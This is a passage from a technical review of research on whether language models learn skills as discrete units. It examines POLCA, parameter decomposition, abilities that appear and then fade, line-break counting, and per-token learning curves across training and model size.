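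Using the chosen directions raises the share of clusters with a hidden breakthrough from 3% to 36%. But the loss levels off at around step 1,000, and about nine-tenths of the directions come from later checkpoints. Each direction is also perpendicular to all earlier ones. This method may favour late bends, although Kangaslahti and colleagues note that a direction's breakthroughs are not directly tied to the step at which they computed it.

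The projected curve can also overstate how much the model improved. Along the direction that isolates carrying, the projected loss of some tokens falls by roughly 4, more than their actual loss at the start. Either other directions cancelled much of this fall, as for prediction D in the example, or the approximation is inaccurate.

### English text

For the second test, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on about 115 million tokens of English Wikipedia. They tracked 12,600 tokens every 200 training steps. They started with 30 directions and discarded four along which the mean loss rose. For each direction, they also dropped the tokens whose projected loss rose, which were just over half of the tokens on average.

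Nobody knows the correct groups here, so the researchers labelled the clusters by grammar. A program assigned a part of speech to each token and to the three before it. For each of these four positions, they found the smallest set of parts of speech that covered 70% of a cluster, and they called the label simple if the set had at most two. Of the 26 remaining directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. The researchers then read the most frequent tokens and the ten most central examples in those clusters and wrote the final labels by hand.

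The clusters they present include:

- repeated newlines
- commas after a parenthetical phrase
- the word "of"
- punctuation after a noun phrase
- the beginning or continuation of a foreign name
- words such as "from" after the first clause of a sentence

Many of these are as simple as QDG's groups for single tokens. A random set of tokens would probably fail the labelling test, but any set that shares one common token would pass it. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that the test also misses skills unrelated to grammar, and they expect the directions without a simple label to contain interpretable clusters too.

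The only baseline for English was plain loss, which gave two clusters. One contained the padding that fills up short documents, and the other contained tokens that continue a noun made of several pieces. Both showed breakthroughs only very early in training. POLCA finds more varied groups, but the researchers did not compare it with random directions on English, even though these had done so well on arithmetic.

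One direction sorted phrases after a comma or colon into two clusters. Phrases in the first rename what came before, as in "a diaeresis, a type of diacritic", while those in the second do something else, such as adding an item to a list. When the projected loss fell for one cluster, it rose for the other, usually by less. Kangaslahti and colleagues suspect that such opposite movements come from competing skills. If so, training shifted the balance between two ways of continuing the text, which doesn't look much like adding an indivisible unit.

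They nevertheless conclude that a breakthrough suggests a naturally discrete category, which the model either has or hasn't learned. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that a smooth loss curve can hide sharp changes along particular directions. In the English examples these changes are small, from around 0.1 to 1, while the loss on the same tokens falls by several units.

Using POLCA on larger models would take a lot of computing resources because it relies on the Hessian and on frequent checkpoints. For most of training, the public Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, five times as far as in the English experiment and 50 times as far as in the arithmetic one.

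### Learning that precedes the drop

Even a sharp drop in the loss itself may come long after the learning that made it possible, as Barak, Edelman and colleagues argued for parity tasks. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* reports that models trained on algorithmic tasks form internal features before the loss falls at all. These features represent intermediate steps of the calculation, which don't improve the answer by themselves. Removing individual features damaged performance, so the models depended on them. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu likewise found that small transformers often develop a partial solution while their performance is still flat.

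This limits any method that groups predictions by when their loss drops. Suppose two skills share three of their four parts, and neither is useful until all four are learned. The loss on predictions that need the first skill could then drop at a different time from the loss on predictions that need the second, so the method would separate them even though most of the learning behind them is shared. Both sets of experiments used algorithmic tasks, where partial knowledge is often useless. In ordinary text, a half-learned skill can still narrow down the next token, so long plateaus of this kind may be less common.

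### Recovering units from a model that names numbers

Minniti and colleagues tried to go beyond grouping predictions by rebuilding a model from the units they found. Their task was writing numbers in English words, which falls between artificial parity problems and ordinary text. For the input 42017, the model has to produce "forty two thousand seventeen" one word at a time. They trained a three-layer transformer with only 29,196 parameters on 300 numbers of up to six digits.

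For each prediction $e$, layer and stretch of training $t$, they calculated how much the overall training update should reduce the loss on that prediction. They call this amount its priority:

$$P(e,t) \approx \Lambda_t\,\langle \nabla L_e,\ \nabla L_{\text{train}}\rangle$$

The gradients are taken with respect to one layer's weights, and $\Lambda_t$ is the learning rate summed over the stretch. The calculation is closely related to POLCA's first-order formula. In plain gradient descent, the weights move against the training gradient, so summing POLCA's changes over a complete set of directions gives the same quantity with the opposite sign. Minniti and colleagues split this quantity by layer instead of by direction.

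They then look for units whose contributions add up to the priorities:

$$P(e,t) \approx \sum_q a_q(e)\,\rho_q(t), \qquad a_q(e) \in \{0,1\},\quad \rho_q(t) \ge 0$$

The number $a_q(e)$ is 1 if prediction $e$ uses unit $q$ and 0 if not, and $\rho_q(t)$ tracks when the model learns the unit. Suppose one unit contributes 3 in the first stretch of training and another contributes 2 in the second. A prediction that uses only the first unit has priorities of 3 and 0, and a prediction that uses both has 3 and 2. A prediction can therefore use several units, as in POLCA.

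The algorithm adds one unit at a time and stops when the next would explain less than 3% of the original variation in its layer. This gave 13 units, and lowering the threshold to 1% gave 22. Three of the 13 appeared almost immediately, and the model learned the others between roughly steps 250 and 1,500.

The formula allows a unit to be used only completely or not at all, so the binary pattern is an assumption and can't count as a finding. Minniti and colleagues measured how much this assumption worsens the fit. The 13 units explained between 45% and 53% of the variation in each layer, while a decomposition with the same number of components but without these restrictions explained between 75% and 79%. An unrestricted decomposition always fits at least as well, so the gap doesn't prove that learning is gradual. But the discrete units leave out about half of what happened in training. Part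 of what they leave out is negative priority, which occurs when an update makes a prediction worse. It accounts for about a fifth of the total, and the formula can't represent it.

### How well the rebuilt model works

Minniti and colleagues next trained a new model in which each of the 13 units has a gate that switches it on or off and three small components that write its output. They fitted this model to 200 checkpoints of the original, so that it would reproduce both the final behaviour and its development. They compared the two on 300 numbers that were not in the training data:

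| | Original transformer | Rebuilt model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 29,196 | 10,432 |
| Words correct, given the right preceding words | 93.1% | 86.3% |
| Complete number names correct | 70.3% | 45.7% |

The two models chose the same word in 84.7% of cases. With these accuracies, they would agree on a correct word about 80% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated, and they could agree at most about 93% of the time. The rebuilt model therefore preserves much of the original's competence, but there is only modest evidence that it makes the same mistakes, which would be a stronger sign of a similar mechanism.

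The units are partly interpretable. Minniti and colleagues matched each to a simple description, such as "the output is a number word and this group of digits includes hundreds". On new predictions, the descriptions of six of the 13 units had F1 scores of at least 0.7 out of 1, as did those of 23 of the 39 smaller components. Predictions used between four and five units on average, so the typical prediction is polygenic even in this simple task. For instance, when the model wrote 346 in words, predicting "forty" involved five units.

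The learning order also fits the rule that frequent and easy units are learned first. The rank correlation between learning time and the ratio of frequency to complexity was between −0.74 and −0.78 across three thresholds. The researchers approximated complexity by the number of weight groups that changed. All three results come from one training run, so they don't show whether another run would produce the same units.

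None of the 39 components clearly handled zeros inside a number, as in 3002, and the original transformer made its largest errors on such numbers. Minniti and colleagues then wrote a short program for the task with 20 units. They trained a model with that structure and used its internal signals as extra training targets for a larger ordinary transformer. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 94.7% on complete names, and from 61.7% to 89.0% on numbers with internal zeros. This shows that a good decomposition can help with training, but it provides little evidence about the units that the first transformer learned, since the 20 units came from the researchers' program.

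### Abilities that appear and then vanish

The quanta hypothesis describes learning as pure accumulation, but some abilities do not last.

Li and Sreedhar, in *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on text resembling simple children's stories. They tested it repeatedly during training, using five different random seeds. The model learned most associations between words reproducibly and appeared to retain them. But three of eight abilities related to sentence structure reached a peak between steps 180 and 2,130 and then declined in every seed:

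| Ability | Score at the peak | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a sentence | 74% | 24% |
| Continuing after a modal verb | 87% | 66% |
| Putting adjectives in order | 89% | 64% |

To locate the change, Li and Sreedhar trained the model with two more seeds and used activation patching, which copies activations from one checkpoint into another. For sentence endings, the first three layers mattered most. Patching them changed the score by 38 percentage points in one run and 23 in the other, though the second result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A different attention head was critical in each run. Some of the heads they examined had opposite effects on different tests, which suggests that these heads had taken on a different function. General deterioration would not easily explain this pattern.

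Li and Sreedhar present their work as a source of hypotheses from one small model. A score may also fall for reasons other than forgetting. Early in training, a model might predict a full stop wherever one is plausible, and so do well on a test of sentence endings. As it learns more ways to continue a sentence, it would give the full stop less probability and do worse on the test, even while its predictions of ordinary text improve.

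Research on in-context learning offers clearer evidence that a model can stop using a method that works. In-context learning means working out the answer from examples in the input, without changing the weights. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* used artificial data on which a model could either do this or use associations stored in its weights. The models first learned to use the context and later switched to stored associations, but the training loss kept falling throughout, so the loss curve alone would not reveal the switch.

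It is less clear why a model learns the temporary method at all. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) points out that a final preference for memorising is unsurprising if memorising gives a lower loss, but this doesn't explain why a less accurate general method appears first and then fades. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, attribute both the rise and the fall to strategies that compete but also cooperate.

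A skill can still be discrete if a model loses it later, since it could disappear as suddenly as it arrived. These cases do, however, contradict the assumptions that a model keeps what it has learned and that its abilities depend only on how many skills it has acquired. Both methods for finding units from training history remove much of the evidence of forgetting before they look for skills. POLCA discards predictions that get worse overall along a direction, and Minniti and colleagues leave out negative priorities. Methods that examine only the final weights, such as QDG, can't detect an ability the model has lost.

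## How to test whether a component is real

A clustering algorithm returns groups whether or not the model contains anything like them. The methods that group predictions by gradients, by susceptibilities or by learning time therefore need outside checks. A proposed component can face five tests:

1. Readers can say what its members have in common. This makes the group coherent to a person, but the model may not treat it as one thing.
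2. It is better than a group made without the model, such as all predictions of the same token, or one made from shuffled data. Passing would show that the group contains information about the model.
3. It comes back with another training run, another sample of text or another number of clusters, so it isn't an accident of one analysis.
4. A different method finds it too. An artefact of one procedure is then less likely, unless both methods share a bias.
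5. Changing one part of the model changes these predictions and few others. This is the strongest test, because it shows that the predictions depend on something that most others don't need.

Even a component that passed all five tests might not be a quantum, because a model could learn a skill gradually and still end up with a separate mechanism for it.

### Readable themes and simple baselines

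Reading a component's examples is a lenient test if the reader already knows its label. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use a stricter test for parts of a model's weights. They give a language model several inputs on which a part is active and one on which it isn't, and ask it to pick out the intruder. For groups of predictions, a hard version would use an intruder with the same token as the others, such as a newline that ends a paragraph among four newlines in fixed-width text.

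The token matters because most groups come close to containing only one token. In the susceptibility clusters of Gordon and colleagues, the average token entropy within a cluster is 1.23, about what two to four equally common tokens would give, depending on whether the unit is bits or nats. The clusters do reflect more than the token, since they separate multiplication signs from asterisks that mark italics. But a program that looked at the neighbouring words could also separate many of these uses.

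One test would be to shuffle the responses among predictions, separately for each part of the model, and then repeat the clustering. This would destroy any pattern across parts but keep each part's range of values. Gordon and colleagues don't report such a test. Their control altered the weights without regard to the loss, but it still used the real model and real text, so its 288 clusters don't show how many would appear by chance.

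### Matching clusters to autoencoder features

For a comparison with another method, Gordon and colleagues used features that other researchers had extracted from Pythia-70M with sparse autoencoders. No such features were available for Pythia-14M, the source of the clusters. The matching rule works as follows:

1. Take up to 30 examples from a cluster and run Pythia-70M on about 60 tokens of text around each target token.
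2. Count a feature as active on the target if its activation there is at least 0.1 and is among the highest tenth of its activations in that stretch of text.
3. Declare a match if the feature is active on the target in at least 80% of the examples.

By this rule, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) matched a feature. Gordon's team also checked each matching feature on examples from 20 other clusters, and nearly all were active on fewer than 5% of those examples. The 5% figure measures how specific the features are, not how often a cluster would match a feature by chance, which the researchers don't report.

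The chance level should be close to zero for groups of unrelated predictions, because a match requires a feature to be active on 24 of the 30 targets, and an unrelated feature would be active on about a tenth of them at most. The chance level could be high for groups that share a token, because the researchers read the features at the predicted token itself. A model predicts the 31st token of a text from its activations at the 30th, but the comparison uses the activations at the 31st, where the model has already received that token as input. A feature that only detects commas could therefore match any cluster of commas, regardless of how the model predicted them.

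The published list of clusters supports this concern. Gordon and colleagues single out some clusters as fixed phrases, some as different uses of one token, and some as higher-level patterns, most of which include several tokens. Their match rates differ widely:

| Kind of cluster | Example | Clusters | With a matching feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | "States" after "United" | 23 | 20 |
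| One use of a token | `*` as a multiplication sign | 14 | 7 |
| Higher-level pattern | "will", "must" and "should" after a subject | 18 | 3 |

One of the three matches in the last row is also a single token, a double space between multiple-choice options. The method's results match those of autoencoders most for clusters that a list of word pairs could reproduce, and least for clusters that would be better evidence of a skill.

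The unmatched half may include real components. The rule requires one feature to cover almost the whole cluster, but autoencoders usually describe an input with several features at once, so two features that each covered half of a cluster would not count as a match. The features also come from a different model, and from only three of its layers. Some unmatched clusters may be artefacts of the clustering, but this comparison doesn't show which.

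### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition provides a check from inside the model because it doesn't begin with groups of predictions. Braun and colleagues, working with the AI company Goodfire, call their version adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. They trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them non-embedding, on part of The Pile. They then rewrote each of its 24 weight matrices, apart from the token tables, as a sum of simple parts:

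$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each part responds to one direction in its input, $v_c$, and writes in one direction of its output, $u_c$. For example, if $v_c = (1, 0)$ and $u_c = (0, 2)$, an input of (3, 5) gives an output of (0, 6), and changing the 5 would not change the output.

A second network estimates how important each part is for each token in a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a part has an importance of 0, removing some or all of it should leave the prediction unchanged, even when any combination of other unneeded parts is removed too. Suppose one part adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3. Removing both has no effect, but removing either one alone changes the score, so VPD should count both as needed. There are too many combinations to try them all, so during training the program tries random ones and also searches for those that change the prediction most.

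The model had room for 38,912 parts but used only about 10,000, with an average of 205 at each position in the text. With all parts included, the loss was 2.72 nats, compared with 2.71 for the original model. Keeping only the parts that the second network marked as needed raised the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model had reached that level after 8% to 12% of its training. The selected parts therefore miss much of what the model learned later, possibly including its rarer skills.

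The test with harmful combinations gave a mixed result. Braun and colleagues searched for a harmful combination of supposedly unneeded parts and measured how far the predictions moved from the original ones using the KL divergence, which is zero if they are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160, by which point the predictions had broken down. A part that the method labels as unneeded can therefore matter in some combinations, though Braun's team argues that complete resistance to such a search wouldn't necessarily be desirable.

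VPD did better on a version of the third test. Braun's team repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many available parts, and the number in use stayed about the same. They ran the same check on transcoders, networks that imitate a layer's calculation using a few features at a time. When the transcoders had room for more features, they split their features into narrower ones. The stable number suggests that VPD's parts depend less on an arbitrary choice than QDG's 400 groups do. However, training penalises using many parts, and the strength of that penalty could also affect the number.

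No known study has compared these parts with groups of predictions. They are unlikely to correspond one to one, since a single prediction uses about 205 parts. Many of the parts also respond to the text the model is reading, such as conjunctions, newlines or forms of the verb "to be", whereas the groups are based on the tokens it predicts. If a group reflects one skill, its predictions should share a combination of parts that other predictions seldom use. Researchers could check this by running the examples from a susceptibility cluster through Braun's model.

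The parts also cast doubt on whether attention heads are units of skill. Most of the parts found in the matrices that control attention have weight in all six heads of their layer. Braun and colleagues consider this only weak evidence that the heads compute something together, but it suggests that measuring one head at a time, as susceptibilities do, may divide mechanisms that span several heads. As a further test, they changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing its weights by hand, which they present as a proof of concept.

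Evidence from the preceding method, stochastic parameter decomposition, is more limited. The method tests only random removals and doesn't search for harmful ones. In November 2025, researchers applied it to OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, but Braun and colleagues note that those researchers decomposed only one layer. In the same work, the researchers recovered induction heads in a small transformer trained on an artificial copying task. No application of the method has measured how well the parts withstand harmful combinations of removals, so nobody knows whether the parts from GPT-2 would pass the test that VPD only partly passed.

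### Repeating the analysis with another training run

If a component belongs to the task of predicting text, models trained from different starting weights should all learn it. *PolyPythias* makes this easy to test because it has ten runs per model size, including Pythia-14M and Pythia-70M. Van der Wal and colleagues found that training proceeded very similarly across runs, apart from a few outliers. But they compared performance on test questions and the linguistic information in the models' activations, and two models can match on both while using different components.

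No known study has clustered the same predictions in all ten runs. One could measure agreement by taking pairs of predictions that share a group in one run and counting how many also share a group in another. With 400 groups of equal size, 0.25% of the pairs would share a group again by chance. Groups that contain predictions of only one token would score much higher simply because the text is the same in every run. A fair test would therefore compare only predictions of the same token, to see whether each run divides commas or newlines in the same way.

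The available evidence is about broader patterns. For example, the same induction direction recurred in all four of Baker and colleagues' models. The critical head for sentence endings differed between Li and Sreedhar's two runs, so a behaviour can recur even if its location in the model changes.

### Results by method

A dash in this table means that there is no known result.

| Test | QDG | Gradient Atoms | Susceptibility clusters | POLCA | VPD |
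|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable theme | Partly passed: some groups have none | Passed by the most coherent atoms | Mostly passed: over 90% of examples fit in 7 of 12 clusters | Partly passed: simple labels in 22 of 26 directions | Passed: about as coherent as standard transcoders |
| Better than a simple baseline | – | – | Partly passed: splits one token by use. Shuffled data not tried | Narrowly passed on arithmetic: 97% against 90% for random directions. Random directions not tried on English | – |
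| Recurs | Number of groups varied, but only to compare their sizes | Failed with a much weaker or stronger penalty | Similar with other settings. Other seeds not tried | – | Number of parts stable at four capacities |
| Found by another method | One group, line breaks | – | 50.8% matched a feature, by a rule that favours shared tokens | – | – |
| Specific effect of a change | – | Partly passed: five atoms tried, without random changes for comparison | Not tried on the clusters | – | Partly passed: withstands a short search for harmful removals, but not a long one |

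### Following the line-break skill through the tests

Researchers have applied more of these tests to the component for line breaks in fixed-width text than to most others, though not all in the same model. Michaud and colleagues found it with gradients in Pythia-70M, and Gordon and colleagues found it with susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, using a different sample of text. Its theme is also easy to recognise.

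The component also does better than a group based on the token alone. In the susceptibility list, newlines after a maths question, after a closing brace in code and after the end of a sentence have separate clusters. But the line-break cluster's label mentions only legal text, although the sample also included 60,000 predictions from company emails. Emails often have a fixed line width too, so a cluster based on a general ability to count characters should include both kinds of text. The cluster may partly reflect the type of document.

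The match with an autoencoder feature adds little evidence. The same feature matches clusters of blank lines in legal documents, negations such as "don't", and hyphens in dates, so it can't be specific to line breaks. The check on 20 other clusters could easily miss this, because even if one of these clusters were among the 20 and the feature were active on all of its examples, the overall activation rate would rise by only about 5 percentage points.

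Gurnee and colleagues tested the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku by erasing it, which mainly damaged predictions of newlines. Erasing the same number of random directions did no serious damage. They also made a more precise change in a text with lines of at most 50 characters. The current line had 42, the next word, "aluminum", needed ten more with its space and full stop, and the model predicted a newline. Replacing the encoded count with the average for a different count changed this prediction, and altering six dimensions of the activations was enough to do this.

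Another experiment shows that the mechanism overlaps with other behaviour. Some of the heads that count characters normally attend to the previous newline, but in listings of code changes they attend to the marker `@@`. When Gurnee's team inserted this marker into the text about aluminium, the heads attended to it as well and the model failed to predict the newline. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. Removing the heads would therefore be a poor test of the line-break skill, because it would probably also damage some predictions in code, whereas erasing particular directions is more selective.

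Nobody is known to have made these changes in a small model. Gurnee and colleagues published diagrams of how Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B process a line-break prompt, but both models are many times larger than Pythia-70M. To complete the test, researchers would have to find the character count in Pythia-70M, erase it and check whether the newline predictions in Michaud's group get worse while predictions of other newlines stay the same.

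### A skill that uses a continuous count

Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the line width along a smooth curve, as it does the character count. Some attention heads transform these curves to align each count with a slightly larger width, which makes the heads respond strongly when the line is nearly full. Different heads respond most at different distances from the end of the line, so their combined output gives a precise estimate of the characters remaining. In the model's late layers, this estimate and the length of the next word lie along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary on real text, and it scored 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

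The smooth curve doesn't refute the quanta hypothesis, which is about whether a model has learned a skill. A model could learn the whole procedure suddenly and then use it to track a count that varies smoothly. The final choice between a newline and a word is also discrete.

But a continuous count can be more or less precise, so a model could learn it gradually. After the second layer, estimates of the count from Haiku's activations are still off by about five characters. If lines are 80 characters wide, this is precise enough to rule out a newline at character 30, but not to decide whether a short word fits at character 76. Haiku also builds the count from many heads. Five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the count, and eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97%. Pythia-14M has only four heads per layer, so it may have a cruder count that already improves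 some predictions. Its loss on line breaks could then fall steadily as the count becomes more precise, with no single moment when the model acquires the skill.

Some parts of the skill may also be useful before the model learns the rest. A model that counted characters but couldn't infer the line width might assign a newline a higher probability after 70 characters than after 20. Line breaks would then be polygenic, even though both clustering methods put them in one group.

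Recurrence isn't enough to establish that components are discrete, because pieces of a continuous representation can also recur. The ten features that represent the character count are an example. Gurnee and colleagues trained feature dictionaries of three different sizes and found nearly the same division into ranges each time, so they consider this division canonical in a sense. However, some features covered the same range of about 20 to 45 characters but responded to different line widths.

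Researchers could use the public checkpoints to test more directly whether learning is sudden or gradual. They could measure how precisely a Pythia model encodes the character count at each checkpoint, and compare this with its loss on line breaks. If both improved in a single jump, that would be evidence for a discrete skill. If the encoding became steadily more precise and the loss fell with it, the line-break group would be a real component of behaviour but not a quantum.

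## How the loss on single tokens changes with model size

The loss on a token that needs a particular skill should drop at one model size if models learn the skill all at once, or fall a little with each increase in size if they learn it gradually.

### Single tokens in the Pythia models

Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss on each of about 10 million tokens for seven Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters. The power-law trend in mean loss, with an exponent of 0.083, would give a 38% reduction from the smallest model to the largest if the largest had followed it. Larger models had near-zero loss on a greater share of tokens.

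In the simplest version of the quanta theory, each token depends on one quantum, and learning a quantum always lowers the loss from $b$ to $a$. The distribution of losses would then have two peaks, and a larger model would have more tokens in the lower one. The Pythia losses don't have two peaks, which counts against this version but not against quanta in general, because tokens differ in how predictable they can become. A model can reach near-zero loss on the second half of a common phrase, but not on the first word of a new paragraph. If $a$ and $b$ vary from token to token, the two peaks blur into one broad distribution.

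The loss on some tokens drops at one particular model size, but more typically it drops at several. Michaud and colleagues plot extreme examples of both kinds of token but don't count how many there are of each.

With only seven model sizes, a gradual drop in loss can also look abrupt. Pythia-160M has 4.5 times as many non-embedding parameters as Pythia-70M, so a plot doesn't show whether the loss would fall steadily at sizes between them.

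### One quantum or several

Michaud and colleagues interpret a token whose loss drops sharply once as monogenic and one whose loss falls at several model sizes as polygenic, terms they take from genetics. They expect a spectrum between the two, since some predictions may need a few quanta and others many.

Attributing a gradual fall in a token's loss to several quanta makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Suppose the loss on a token is 6, 5, 4 and 3 nats at four successive model sizes. Three quanta could each have removed one nat, thirty quanta could each have removed a tenth of a nat, or a single skill could have improved steadily. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their classification assumes the hypothesis, so the existence of "polygenic" tokens can't be evidence for it.

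Checking which tokens improve together would make the hypothesis easier to test. A quantum that lowers the loss on a polygenic token should also lower it on some monogenic tokens at the same model size. Researchers could therefore use the drops on monogenic tokens to predict the model sizes at which the loss on a polygenic token should fall. With only seven sizes, however, many unrelated drops would coincide by chance.

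### Fitting one drop to every token

A much larger study comes from the Chinese internet company Xiaohongshu. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, describe the loss on each token by a single S-shaped drop, a sigmoid:

$$\ell_i(a) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\,\big[1 - \sigma(\lambda_i(a-\tau_i))\big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

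Here $a$ is the position on a scaling axis, such as the number of training steps or the size of the model. The loss on token $i$ starts on a plateau, falls by $\Delta_i$ and ends at $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$. The learning time $\tau_i$ is the point where the loss falls most steeply, and $\lambda_i$ sets how abrupt the fall is. The middle 80% of the drop spans $4.4/\lambda_i$ on the axis.

For example, a token's loss might fall from 6 nats to 1 around step 2,000. Then $\Delta_i = 5$, $\tau_i = 2{,}000$ and the loss at step 2,000 is 3.5. If $\lambda_i = 0.1$ per step, most of the drop takes 44 steps. If $\lambda_i = 0.001$, it takes 4,400. The same formula can therefore describe both sudden and very slow learning.

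The rate at which the loss falls forms a bump around the learning time, which Wang and colleagues call a learning pulse:

$$\ell_i'(a) \approx \frac{\Delta_i\lambda_i}{4}\,\mathrm{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{\lambda_i(a-\tau_i)}{2}\right)$$

The pulse has area $\Delta_i$ and width proportional to $1/\lambda_i$. Wang and colleagues allow $\Delta_i$ to be negative, because the loss on some tokens rises.

### From learning times to the average loss

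The average loss falls at a rate equal to the average of all the pulses. To separate when tokens improve from how they improve, Wang and colleagues shift every pulse so that its centre is at zero, and average them to get one shared pulse $g$. The learning times form a distribution $p(\tau)$, the learning-time spectrum. If all tokens had the shared pulse, the average loss would fall at the rate

$$L'(a) \approx \int p(\tau)\,g(a-\tau)\,d\tau$$

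This is a convolution, which places a copy of the pulse at every learning time and adds up the copies. Suppose that each token's loss falls by 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 over three successive steps, and that 14 tokens have their learning times at steps 2, 4 and 6:

| Step | Tokens with this learning time | Total fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.5 |
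| 6 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last column is a smoothed version of the middle one. In the real data, the model learns many tokens early and progressively fewer later, roughly following a power law. The rebuilt rate closely matches the measured one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the average loss follows a power law because of when the model learns different tokens, not because the loss on each token follows its own power law.

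### Training steps, data and model size

They repeated the analysis on three axes:

| Axis | Model | Range | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1.5 billion parameters | Up to 300 billion tokens | One main run, two repeats |
| Amount of data | 290 million parameters | 1 to 35 billion tokens | 50 |
| Model size | Roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters | 10 billion tokens for each model | 60 |

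The text was a mixture of Chinese and English web pages, books, papers, mathematics and code. On all three axes, the learning times had a long tail and the reconstruction matched the measured rate.

The model axis is the most relevant to emergence. Wang and colleagues measure size by the number of calculations per token, from 0.42 billion to 5 billion, because some of their models use only part of their parameters for any one token. The 60 variants cover this range far more densely than seven Pythia models could, but they span only a factor of 12, compared with about 340 for the Pythia models. Even the smallest variant has about 20 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M has outside its token tables, so the study can't show which skills separate the smallest models.

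The larger variants were also trained on little text. A model with 6 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens gets fewer than two tokens per parameter, whereas every Pythia model was trained on 300 billion tokens. Smaller models trained on more text may also learn to predict a token that only the largest variants predict well.

Wang and colleagues tuned the architecture and training settings at each size and built the curve from the best results. Neighbouring points can therefore differ in architecture and training settings as well as size, and a drop in the loss on one token may come from those differences or from chance.

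The choice of scale also affects the estimated learning time. In the formula, $a$ is the size itself, although researchers usually plot scaling curves against its logarithm. If a token's loss fell by the same amount with each doubling of size, half of the total fall between 0.42 and 5 billion calculations would occur in the first 22% of the linear axis. A sigmoid would assign this token an early learning time, even though its loss never dropped suddenly on the logarithmic scale.

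### How much the fit proves

Because the sigmoid's width is a free parameter, a good fit doesn't show that learning is sudden. When $\lambda_i(a-\tau_i)$ runs only from −1 to 1 over the observed range, the sigmoid differs from a straight line by less than 1% of $\Delta_i$. A token whose loss drops twice still gets a single sigmoid, which either fits the larger drop or stretches across both. The method therefore can't identify the tokens that Michaud and colleagues would call polygenic.

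The fitted widths are what matters for this objection. Wang and colleagues give medians for seven kinds of text. The last column converts their values of $\lambda$ into the stretch that contains the middle 80% of the drop:

| Kind of text | Median fall in loss | Median λ | Width of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 0.815 | 0.323 | 13.6 |
| Mathematics | 0.803 | 0.324 | 13.6 |
| English knowledge | 0.792 | 0.264 | 16.6 |
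| Chinese knowledge | 0.829 | 0.313 | 14.0 |
| English questions and answers | 0.796 | 0.298 | 14.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.806 | 0.289 | 15.2 |
| Code | 0.855 | 0.358 | 12.3 |

These numbers show that averaging over all text does not hide very different pulses in different subjects. They don't show that the drops are sudden, because the table gives no unit for $\lambda$. If one unit were a hundredth of the training run, a typical drop would last 14% of the run. There are no comparable widths for the model axis, where it matters most whether a drop happens at one size or is spread over several.

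The median fall of 0.815 is also small. If the loss is in nats, it multiplies the probability of the right token by about 2.3, for instance from 20% to 45%. That doesn't look much like gaining a skill the model lacked, although a token's final loss also depends on how predictable the token is.

The learning times come from the same loss curves that the method reconstructs. If the sigmoids follow the single-token curves, their average must follow the average loss, so this agreement is not independent confirmation. The assumption that tokens share one pulse could have failed, for example if tokens with late learning times had much wider pulses. Wang and colleagues sorted tokens into 40 groups by learning time and found similar average pulses in all of them. This supports the shared pulse, but averaging over a large group can hide considerable differences between its tokens.

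The reconstruction also barely constrains the pulse's exact shape. If the pulse is narrow compared with the spread of learning times, the result is nearly a copy of the spectrum, so a rectangle or triangle of similar width would work about as well. The reconstruction also works if the pulse is wide but shared, so a close match is compatible with both sudden and gradual learning.

In a model with 19 million parameters, Wang and colleagues' reconstruction accounted for 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in the rate at which the average loss fell, across four combinations of training text and vocabulary. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one architecture, data mixture or way of splitting text into tokens. The percentages don't measure how well the sigmoids fit single tokens, and Wang and colleagues give no figure for that on real text. Their many example curves are of tokens with a strong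 signal, which favours clear drops. They have released the curves of a million tokens, so others could compare the sigmoid's fit with that of a straight line, a power law or two drops.

Learning times tend to be earlier for tokens in books and general web pages than for tokens in code, and earlier for common tokens than for rare ones. They are later for tokens that need a long context than for tokens the model can predict from a few words. In three runs with different seeds, the loss on the same example tokens dropped at similar times. These results support the claim that a model improves on different tokens at different times, which is weaker than the claim that it learns each one in a single step.

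### A control with known difficulty

Researchers can't set the difficulty of each token in real text, so Wang and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic expressions with 1 to 10 operations. They counted the loss only on the answer, which was always one of 23 tokens. In one dataset, every length was equally common. In the other, longer expressions were rarer, following a power law.

The model learned the expressions in order of length. When all lengths were equally common, the average loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law, so the data affected the shape of the average curve, as the theory requires. This partly answers the objection about circularity, since the researchers set the difficulty without looking at the loss curves. The model also learned the test examples in a similar order with both datasets, with a correlation of 0.87 between the two orders across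 5,955 examples.

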